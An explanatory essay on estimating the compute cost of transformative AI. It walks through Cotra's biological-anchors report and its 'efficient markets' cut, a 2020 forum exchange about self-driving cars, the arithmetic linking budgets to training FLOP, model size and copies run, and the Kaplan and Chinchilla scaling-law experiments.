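# Separating model size, training duration and parallelism when estimating the compute cost of transformative AI

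## Why spending on machine learning was used as evidence about transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. People who try to forecast its arrival often start from computing power, because there is a long record of the price of computing power. They can then use spending as evidence. If companies have already spent a great deal on machine learning without building transformative AI, then building it presumably costs more than they have spent.

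The strength of that reasoning depends on what the money bought. A company can spend a hundred million dollars on one enormous model, a small model trained for a very long time, thousands of copies of a small model, or engineers' salaries, and a forecaster who sees only the total cannot tell which. A dispute over this point began in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, and several readers discussed one passage in it.

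### The basic quantities

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Parameters are like the sliders on a recording studio's mixing desk. Each slider changes the sound a little, and the engineer sets them by listening. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

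One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) explains that each parameter in a simple network takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP, every time the network processes an input, so a network that does twice the arithmetic per input has twice the parameters.

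To train a model, engineers feed it examples and measure how wrong its outputs are, and a program then adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have made the outputs less wrong. Each adjustment is a training step, and the examples used for it are a batch. A larger batch gives a more reliable indication of how to change the parameters, but they still change only once per step. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra gave the example of a model that needs 100 million examples. She said that, surprisingly often, the best way to train it is to use batches of 100,000 examples and take only 1,000 steps.

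A training run is the whole process of turning an untrained network into a finished one, and its training compute is the total FLOP used. Inference is the use of the finished model, and a company can run many copies of one model at the same time. Having many copies is different from having many chips. OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* describes an arrangement in which each chip holds only a few layers of a single model and passes its results to the next chip. A thousand chips in use may therefore be running one large network or a thousand small ones.

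### What Cotra asked

Cotra told Filan that by transformative AI she meant software that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She left open whether one program or many would do this. But she needed something more specific for her calculations, so she settled on a "transformative model", a single trained model that would bring about the change if people ran copies of it everywhere.

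She then asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and in what year somebody could afford to train it, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. She used that year as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive, but granted that it might arrive sooner if a collection of specialised models could transform the economy, or later if training data were scarce.

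No one knew the answer to Cotra's question about training, so she based her estimates on biology. Her central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, which assumes that each synapse (a connection between nerve cells) fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. She used this and some related figures to build six hypotheses about training compute, two of which matter for the dispute over spending.

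The Lifetime Anchor starts from the computation a brain does between birth and age 32, which is about 10^9 seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra assumed that engineers would need about a thousand times more than nature does, so her central estimate is near 10^27 FLOP. The Short Horizon Neural Network hypothesis assumes a model that does somewhat more computation per second than the brain and learns from tasks that give quick feedback. Its central estimate is near 10^31 FLOP. At the top of her range, repeating all of animal evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP.

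Each hypothesis is a probability distribution that spreads Cotra's confidence over a wide range of possible amounts. She told Filan that the combined range covered about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### The "efficient markets" cut

Distributions that wide include amounts of computation that companies had already bought. In 2019, the training run that used the most compute was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Cotra estimated that it used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Taken at face value, the Lifetime Anchor implied a substantial probability that even less compute would have been enough to train a transformative model.

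Cotra did not believe that a training run the size of AlphaStar's could produce a transformative model. Such a model would be worth an immense amount of money, and large technology companies could easily have paid for a run of that size or one many times larger. If a run of that size were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model by 2020, or at least lesser models with a massive economic effect. No company had done either, so the required amount of compute is probably higher. She called this an "efficient markets" argument, after the idea in finance that bargains do not last long because somebody buys them.

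She then turned the argument into a correction. She set the probability of any amount below 10^23 FLOP to roughly zero. She left everything above 10^27 alone, since she saw no strong evidence of this type against amounts that large. Between those two values she let the evidence fade evenly with each factor of ten. If one reads this as a multiplier on the original probability of an amount C, the rule is:

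w(C) = (log10 C − 23) / 4, for C between 10^23 and 10^27

Cotra cut the probability of 10^24 FLOP to a quarter of its original value, that of 10^25 FLOP to half and that of 10^26 FLOP to three quarters. The remaining probabilities no longer added up to one, so she renormalised them by scaling them all up by the same factor.

For example, suppose a hypothesis gives a 20% chance that the required amount of compute is below 10^23, a 20% chance that it is exactly 10^25, and a 60% chance that it is above 10^27. The cut removes all of the first 20% and half of the second, leaving 70%. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.7 makes them add up to 100% again, so the chance of 10^25 becomes about 14% and the chance of more than 10^27 becomes about 86%. The largest amounts became more likely only because the smaller ones became less likely.

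In the report, the cut removed about 30% of the probability in the Lifetime Anchor, about 10% of that in the Short Horizon hypothesis, and less than 5% of that in each of the others. Cotra also trusted a hypothesis less overall if it had put much of its probability on values she thought could not be right. She gave the Lifetime Anchor a weight of only 5%, though she also had other doubts about it, including that existing models already needed far more experience than a human gets in a lifetime.

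In the interview she restated the rule in dollars. She thought it very unlikely that a transformative model would cost only a million dollars and nobody would have trained it, but she was indifferent at 30 billion dollars. The two versions roughly agree, since at a million dollars per 10^23 FLOP, 10^27 FLOP would cost ten billion dollars.

The cut drew two objections. In one, people who expected transformative AI within about five years told Cotra that she overestimated how efficient markets are. She admitted to Filan that she was more or less ruling out their view in advance, though "not in an absolute sense".

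The other objection was that the high end of the range should be cut as well as the low end. A commenter on the draft conceded that the boom in deep learning was smaller than one would expect if one more factor of ten in compute would bring transformative AI, but argued that it was also a good deal bigger than one would expect if fifteen more were needed. Cotra answered that the evidence against low amounts applies to particular orders of magnitude, so she took probability away from those within each hypothesis. Her doubts about very high amounts did not single out any order of magnitude, so she gave less weight to the high-compute hypotheses instead. This answer is reasonable as a matter of method, but the low-end correction follows an explicit rule while the high-end correction rests on her judgement, which makes it harder for a reader to check whether the high-end correction is large enough.

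### The exchange about self-driving cars

Cotra posted the draft to the forum LessWrong in 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, asking for feedback and warning that the particular numbers were still in flux. A commenter, Ofer, quoted the passage about efficient markets and asked for concrete examples of models that would have a massive economic impact, did not exist in 2020, and ought to appear before enough compute for a transformative model became affordable. The request was fair, because the argument relied on the absence of such models and so needed to specify what they would be.

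Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of self-driving cars, whose developers were well funded and had spent considerably more than AlphaStar's training budget but were "not there yet". Vaniver was less sure about other candidates. A program that answers calls in a call centre would be moderately valuable, and several companies seemed to be working on one, including Apprente, a start-up that McDonald's had bought the year before. Vaniver did not know how those companies' spending on machine learning compared with AlphaStar's, or whether the product would count as "massive". Vaniver also suggested robot hands good enough to replace the people who pick goods in warehouses.

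Cotra's report partly answers Ofer. She guessed that models trained on tasks with quick feedback could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. Her examples were customer service, the work of personal and research assistants, routine programming and repetitive handwork in factories, and she too mentioned Apprente. Early products for some of this work existed in 2020, and she described code-completion programs as already "a little bit useful". On her account, such products had not yet had a large economic effect.

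A third commenter asked Vaniver whether those massive expenditures had gone into making large neural networks, training networks for a long time, having "loads of them in parallel", or something else, such as researchers' salaries. The commenter guessed that the networks used by Tesla, Waymo and similar companies, and those in call-centre programs and robots, had at least two orders of magnitude fewer parameters than GPT-3, which means at most about 1.75 billion. The commenter gave no figures to support this guess.

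### The inference in dispute

Vaniver was answering a request for examples and did not set out an argument. But the example suggests one, and the reply makes sense only as an objection to it. In steps, it runs:

1. Developers of self-driving cars have spent far more on machine learning than AlphaStar's training cost.
2. Spending on that scale buys networks that are correspondingly large and have correspondingly large training compute. (The reply attacks this premise.)
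3. The networks that these companies built still cannot replace human drivers.
4. A transformative model would have to do work at least as difficult as driving.
5. Therefore networks of the size and training compute that such sums can buy are not enough for a transformative model.

The reply does not dispute premises 1 or 3. Premise 4 is plausible but not certain, because Cotra told Filan that a transformative model could be better than people at some things and still worse at others, and driving might be one of those others. The objection rests mainly on premise 2.

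That premise combines two claims. The first is that a large budget means a large amount of training compute, and the second is that a large amount of training compute means a large model. The uses of money that the commenter listed undermine different claims. Salaries undermine the first, because a company can pay a thousand engineers for years and train only modest networks. Long training undermines only the second, because a small network trained on an enormous number of examples may still use an enormous number of FLOP. Running networks in parallel could undermine either. Copies that gather experience during a training run add to its training compute without making the model larger, whereas copies that steer customers' cars are doing inference and add nothing to training compute.

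This matters because Cotra's cut applies to training compute, whatever the size of the model. If a car company had used 10^25 FLOP to train a tiny network and the network still drove badly, that would be some evidence about what 10^25 FLOP can achieve, but it would be no evidence about compute if the company had spent what that training cost on engineers instead.

However, model size also matters. Cotra thought the Lifetime Anchor was most likely to be true if a fairly small model was enough, one that does 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per second of experience and has a similar number of parameters. That is much smaller than her main estimate for a transformative network, about 3 × 10^14 parameters, but close to the size of GPT-3. If the commenter's guess was right, the networks in cars were at least 57 times smaller than the low end of that range. Their failure to drive would then be weak evidence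 against the version of the Lifetime Anchor that Cotra considered most plausible, because no car company had built a network of the relevant size.

### What Cotra's own argument needs

If the reply is entirely right, and the car companies spent their billions on salaries, test vehicles and small networks, then Vaniver's example loses most of its force. Cotra's argument loses much less, because it was about what companies could have afforded and did not depend on any one industry's budget. Several companies had the money for a training run costing a hundred or a thousand times as much as AlphaStar's, and success would have given them the most valuable product in history. Showing that car companies did not fund such a run gives more reason to ask her question, which is why nobody did.

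Cotra also argued that if the low end of the Lifetime Anchor were correct, the economic value AI adds each year would have to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions in a very short time, and economic growth would have to rise from about 3% a year to about 30% without passing through the rates in between. Technologies seldom develop that way. She accepted that markets are not always efficient and that progress is not always continuous, but she still would have expected AI to be earning far more by 2020, and investors to value it far more highly, if a transformative model had been within easy reach.

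Her argument does require that somebody would have known to try. A company that could pay a billion dollars for a training run will not do so unless it believes the run may work, and in 2020 few companies had reason to believe it. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post from the months after GPT-3 appeared, uses "overhang" to mean a period in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but have not done so because nobody has realised that it is possible. The post expresses the fear that the world was already in an overhang, that companies could build systems orders of magnitude more powerful than any in existence, and that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger within months.

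The strength of the objection depends on the amount of compute. Researchers had trained models, including AlphaStar, with up to about 10^23 FLOP, and none was transformative. This evidence is not conclusive, since they might have trained the wrong kind of model. As of 2019, hardly any models had been trained with more compute than AlphaStar, so the case against 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP rested almost wholly on the belief that companies would have noticed and taken the opportunity. Cotra's rule already weakens over this range, but a reader who trusts corporate foresight less could make it weaken sooner, for instance by leaving probabilities above 10^25 FLOP unchanged. This choice would matter most for the Lifetime Anchor and make almost no difference to the hypotheses near the top of her range, which had very little probability below 10^27 FLOP.

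## The arithmetic linking a budget to a model's size

Getting from a company's budget to the size of its model takes several steps, and each step needs a number that the budget does not contain. The first steps are additions:

total spending = salaries + data and overheads + compute

compute = final run + experiments + inference

The final run is the training run that produces the finished model. Experiments include small trial runs, failed runs, and runs repeated with different settings. Inference includes answering customers' requests and generating text to train later models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) divides costs similarly, into hardware, energy and research staff, and covers experiments as well as training runs.

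Experiments can cost more than the run they prepare for. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), a budgeting guide from the company AI21 Labs, priced one training run for a 1.5-billion-parameter model at $80,000, and ten runs of each of two configurations at $1.6 million. In *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a variant of the usual language-model design, the main set of published runs took about 3,700 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), while unpublished exploratory runs took about 7,000.

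The next step is a multiplication:

final-run FLOP = dollars spent on the final run × FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar depends on how fast a chip is, how much of that speed the run achieves, and what an hour on the chip costs. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) put it at about 10^17 for the largest training runs known in 2020. Chips have since become faster. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is close to 10^15. If a run achieves 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and a chip-hour costs $2, a dollar buys

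10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 / 2 = 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP

This calculation suits a company that rents its chips. A company that buys them pays in one year for chips it will use for several, so its capital spending that year can be far larger than the cost of any training run.

### Counting the operations

There are two ways to break down the FLOP of a training run. One starts from the model and its data. For language models the data come in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the rule is:

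training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the sum of three calculations that each take two FLOP per parameter for each token. The first is the forward pass, in which the model processes the token with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the layers to find how to reduce the error. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before, and how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which it needs to adjust them. Each of these two calculations is a multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models that analyse satellite data, gives the full derivation. The program adjusts the parameters only once per batch, so the compute this takes is usually negligible.

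OpenAI was already using the rule in 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives it as 6 × parameters × batch size × steps. This is equivalent to 6 × parameters × tokens, because the batch size multiplied by the number of steps is the number of tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

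For ordinary language models, the rule is accurate enough for this dispute. It leaves out most of the computation used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a text, and this computation grows with the length of the text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for two models in Meta's Llama 2 family, which is 12% higher than the rule's estimate for one and 13% higher for the other.

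The error can be enormous for other kinds of network. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, apply the same parameters at many places in an image. A layer that applies 2,000 parameters at 40,000 positions does 160 million FLOP per image in the forward pass, or 80,000 per parameter instead of two. A convolutional network with few parameters may therefore still take a lot of compute to train. Epoch AI recommends counting two FLOP per connection instead of two per parameter, since a reused parameter makes many connections.

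For mixture-of-experts models, the rule should also count only the active parameters, meaning those used on any one token. A dense model uses every parameter on every token, but a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on any one token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already included the fraction of parameters active on each token in its compute calculations.

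Developers' reported chip-hours support counting active parameters. The following figures come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, except those for Llama, which come from Willison's *DeepSeek v3*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 30.8 million |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million |
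| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 5 billion | not published | 2.1 million |

The top three models were trained on almost the same number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has the most total parameters of the three but took the fewest chip-hours to train. Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 and has 11 times as many active parameters. The match is partly luck, since the two developers used different number formats and software, but total parameters would have ranked the two models' chip-hours in the wrong order.

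A saving in FLOP does not always produce an equal saving in money. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared models with 1, 4, 16 and 32 experts, matched for size, languages and length of training. The models with 32 experts typically needed 1.69 times as many chip-hours as those with one, because the chips ran at 22.0% of their peak speed instead of 35.7%. These models had at most 590 million parameters, so the difference may not be the same for large ones. Still, a forecaster who assumes the same FLOP per dollar for both designs may overestimate how much compute a mixture-of-experts developer bought.

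### Counting the chips

The other way to break down training compute starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Runs fall short of the peak because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some work does not divide evenly among them. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation.

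*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives enough detail to estimate training compute in two ways. The larger model is dense and has 32 billion parameters, and its main training stage used 5.5 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. The same stage took 9.5 days on 512 H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 chip-hours. At the reported utilisation of 41%, those chip-hours amount to 1.43 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third more.

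Lost time explains most of the gap. Each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second when the run was going well, and at that speed 5.5 trillion tokens would have taken only 780,000 chip-hours. Crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble took up the remaining fifth of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from operations that the rule of six omits. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates would have overestimated the training compute by about 35%, a small error by the standards of this subject.

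Both breakdowns describe the same number, so they can be set equal:

6 × parameters × tokens = chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

The values on the right-hand side give the product of parameters and tokens, but neither one separately. Knowing the parameters and tokens gives the chip-hours the run needed at a given speed and utilisation, but not whether the developer used a few chips for a long time or many chips for a short time. A run may therefore be long because of a large model, a lot of data, few chips or poor utilisation. After the first release of Olmo 3, the developers continued one stage of training for another 21 days on 224 chips, and the model still had 32 billion parameters.

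OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has less than a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's active parameters, but its training took about three quarters as many chip-hours. If its chips had run at 40% utilisation and done nothing except process training text, 2.1 million chip-hours would have been enough for about 100 trillion tokens. We cannot tell from the chip-hours whether it trained on that much text, utilisation was much lower, or other phases of training took many of the hours.

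### Four things called parallelism

The commenter who replied to Vaniver in 2020 suggested that the money might have gone into running networks "in parallel". The phrase has at least four meanings, which affect the calculation differently.

If utilisation stays the same, doubling the number of chips halves the time a training run takes, without changing the training compute or the model's size. A cluster may also be training several models at once. At one stage, the Olmo 3 developers used 1,024 chips to train four versions of the same model simultaneously, on 256 chips each, to compare settings.

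**Examples in a batch.** Olmo 3's larger model used batches of 8 million tokens, so 5.5 trillion tokens took about 690,000 steps. Doubling the batch size with the same number of tokens would have halved the number of steps without changing the FLOP. A larger batch can be split across more chips, which is why people often confuse batch size with the number of chips. But a single chip could also process a large batch piece by piece and update the parameters only once at the end.

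In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score and learns from the result. Developers often run many copies at once to collect attempts faster. Each copy of a dense language model uses two FLOP per parameter to produce a token, and learning from that token takes another six, for a total of at least eight. Some methods also use separate models to judge the attempts, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts their operations too. All of this is training compute, but it doesn't make the finished model larger. The reinforcement-learning stage of MiniMax-M1, a model with 456 billion parameters, used 512 chips for three weeks and cost $0.53 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

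After training a model, a company can run as many copies of it as it has chips for. Each copy uses two FLOP per active parameter for every token, and none of this is training compute. A company with a small model and many customers may spend more on computing than one with a large model and few customers.

### A project with $100 million

To see how much these distinctions matter, suppose a company spends $100 million in total and a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP, as calculated above.

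If every dollar goes to the final run, the run uses 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company must still decide how to divide that between parameters and tokens. A common rule, which comes from experiments on making the best use of a fixed amount of compute, is 20 tokens per parameter. The training compute is then

6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

The number of parameters is the square root of 7.2 × 10^25 / 120, or about 775 billion.

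Now suppose that 30% of the money pays for staff, which leaves $70 million for compute, and that 20% of the compute goes to the final run, with the rest going to experiments and inference. The final run costs $14 million and uses 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has about 290 billion parameters. Spending on the final run has fallen by a factor of seven, but the model has shrunk by a factor of only 2.7.

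A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model, because each token costs less to generate. If the company trains the model on 1,000 tokens per parameter, the 120 in the formula becomes 6,000, and the same $14 million pays for a model with 41 billion parameters.

| | All money to the final run | $14 million to the final run | $14 million, more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
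| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Tokens | 15.5 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Parameters | 775 billion | 290 billion | 41 billion |

The same budget has produced models that differ in size by a factor of 19. The example's split between staff, experiments and the final run is invented, but its ratio of 1,000 tokens per parameter is realistic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on two later models, describes a larger model with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, or about 670 tokens per active parameter. The smaller model has 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per active parameter.

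By the rule of six, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in its main training stage, almost exactly as much as the $14 million run in the example. So a run of about 10^25 FLOP can produce a dense model with 290 billion parameters, a dense model with 41 billion, or a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active.

Mixture-of-experts models also make "tokens per parameter" ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter but 400 per active parameter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies the 20-token rule to total parameters and concludes that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on roughly the recommended amount of data. Applying the rule to active parameters would instead imply that it was trained on about twenty times the recommended amount. Reports of the ratio should therefore specify which parameters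 they count.

### How many copies the training chips could run

Cotra defined a transformative model by what would happen if people ran copies of it everywhere, so the number of copies its developer could run matters. The chips used for the final training run give a starting point for estimating that number, since they become available once training ends.

During training these chips together perform 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, divided by the duration in seconds, every second. A running copy needs 2 × parameters FLOP for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens it produces per second. Dividing the chips' speed by the needs of one copy gives

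copies = 3 × training tokens / (duration in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

The number of parameters cancels when calculating how many copies of a dense model its training chips could run, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. If training the 290-billion-parameter model took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each copy produces ten tokens per second, the chips could run about 200,000 copies. The 41-billion-parameter model was trained on seven times as many tokens, so the same chips could run about 1.4 million copies of it.

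The formula leaves out memory. The $14 million run uses 7 million chip-hours, or about 2,900 chips for 100 days, so 200,000 copies would mean about 70 per chip. At one byte per parameter, a single set of 290 billion parameters takes up 290 gigabytes, but an H200, the chip used in the *DeepLoop* experiments, has 141 gigabytes of memory. In practice, several chips share one set of parameters and work on many conversations at once. A "copy" in the formula is best understood as one of these conversations.

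Each stream still needs its own memory to store a record of the text so far, which grows with the text. DeepSeek redesigned the attention mechanism in DeepSeek-V4 partly for this reason, and at a million tokens the larger V4 model needs a tenth as much of this memory as the company's previous model. Mixture-of-experts models have a further difficulty because the chips must hold all the parameters, while only the active ones cancel in the formula.

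The formula also assumes that chips achieve the same utilisation when they run a model as when they train it. They often achieve less, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips must fetch its parameters from memory again for each one. If utilisation fell from 40% to 10%, the 200,000 copies would become 50,000. The number of copies also depends on the assumed speed. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives 60 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3, and at that speed the chips could run about 34,000 copies, each working six times as fast. But the formula counts only the chips from the final run. If the company in the example used the rest of its compute budget over the same 100 days, it had five times as many chips as the formula counts.

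Several forecasts use this type of calculation, and their results differ widely. In the example, 200,000 copies running for 100 days do about 55,000 years of work. *What will GPT 2030 look like* estimates that the developer of a language model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 0.4 million to 10 million. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, estimates that several hundred million copies could run for about a year each.

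Most of the difference comes from assumptions about training. Karnofsky followed Cotra's framework, in which training a model takes vastly more compute than running it. For the compute used in training to be enough to run 300 million copies for a year at ten tokens per second, a developer would have to train the model on about 3 × 10^16 tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as were used for DeepSeek-V4. Running fewer copies would require far fewer training tokens. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects developers to be able to run millions of copies of a powerful model with their training resources. The hardware for a 100-day training run on 33 trillion tokens could already run 1.1 million copies at ten tokens per second. Amodei also expects each copy to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would take considerably more hardware.

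### How errors carry over

If a developer keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed, the size of its model is

parameters = √(training FLOP / (6 × tokens per parameter))

Because the number of parameters grows with the square root of spending, an error in the budget produces a smaller error in model size. Someone who overestimates spending on the final run by a factor of 100 overestimates the number of parameters by a factor of 10. Epoch AI's labels for its compute estimates indicate how large errors in compute might be. A "confident" estimate should be right to within a factor of 3, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7 in model size, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 31, or 5.6 in model size.

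The square-root relation between compute and model size is a finding about how best to train, and forecasters have used other exponents. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as training compute to the power 0.73, so a hundredfold error in spending would produce a 29-fold error in size. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* used exponents between one half and two thirds, which would make the error in size between 10-fold and 22-fold. Its author later added a warning that the analysis did not account for newer models that had done better with more data.

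Errors grow when a forecaster works in the other direction, from the size of a transformative model to its training compute. If the size is wrong by a factor of 10, the compute estimate will be wrong by a factor of 100. An error in the number of tokens per parameter adds to this, and it can arise even when the forecaster knows the training compute exactly. In the example, raising the number of tokens per parameter from 20 to 1,000 reduced the model's size by a factor of seven without changing spending.

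These formulas don't apply if something other than the budget fixes the model's size. For example, a network that has to run on a car's computer cannot keep growing with the budget, so a company with more money can only train it for longer, run more experiments or hire more people. The commenter in the 2020 exchange guessed that such networks had at most about 1.75 billion parameters. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, training a dense language model of that size would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which cost about $180,000 at 2020 prices. If networks in cars were comparable, a company that had spent $100 million on machine learning must have spent almost all of it on something other than one final training run. The comparison is loose, because a network that processes camera images may do thousands of times more arithmetic per parameter than a language model.

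## Experiments on dividing compute between model size and training length

The $100 million example used a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers found that ratio by training many models of different sizes with equal amounts of compute and checking which ones predicted text best. Their experiments are also relevant to an objection to separating model size from compute. If every developer picks the size that makes the best use of its compute, a forecaster can work out either one from the other.

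Most of these experiments measure loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3.

### Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla test

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of the increase to train a larger model. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, which leaves an exponent of 0.27 for the number of tokens. With ten times the compute, a developer would therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built larger models without training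 them on more text. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, is larger than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best size in three ways. One was to train each size of model for four different lengths and then find, for each amount of compute, the run with the lowest loss. Another was to choose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and train a range of sizes on each. At any given budget the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest saw too little text, so a graph of loss against size had a valley, with the best size at the bottom. They also fitted a formula to all the results:

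loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because no one can foresee every word of a text. The term with A is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the term with B is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens.

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of model size with compute. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. The gap between this rule and Kaplan's widens with scale. If compute grows 10,000-fold, the best model size grows about 830-fold under Kaplan's exponent and 100-fold under an exponent of 0.50.

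Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Kaplan's at 10^21 FLOP. Kaplan's rule recommended a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs recommended one of about 2.8 billion. They trained both with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

For a much larger test, they estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and trained one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, Gopher used 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP and Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10^23, so the budgets were close. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language and reasoning tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher averaged 54.4%.

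Besides size and training length, Chinchilla differed from Gopher in three ways. Its developers used a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters, stored the parameters more precisely during training, and slightly changed the mix of texts. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new procedure and the extra precision on a model with 680 million parameters, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher therefore probably didn't come from its size. The comparison at 10^21 FLOP was better controlled, and it also favoured the smaller model.

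### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with Kaplan's results to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, however short. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They reproduced Kaplan's method, then corrected one thing at a time and re-estimated the exponent for model size after each change.

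| Method | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the decay of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Their starting point is close to 0.88, which was Kaplan's figure before a correction for batch size reduced it to 0.73. The warm-up, a period at the start of a run in which the learning rate rises gradually, mattered more than the later decay of the learning rate, which had little effect. Kaplan and colleagues had given every model the same warm-up, and the small ones needed extra tokens to complete it. This made small models appear to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with size.

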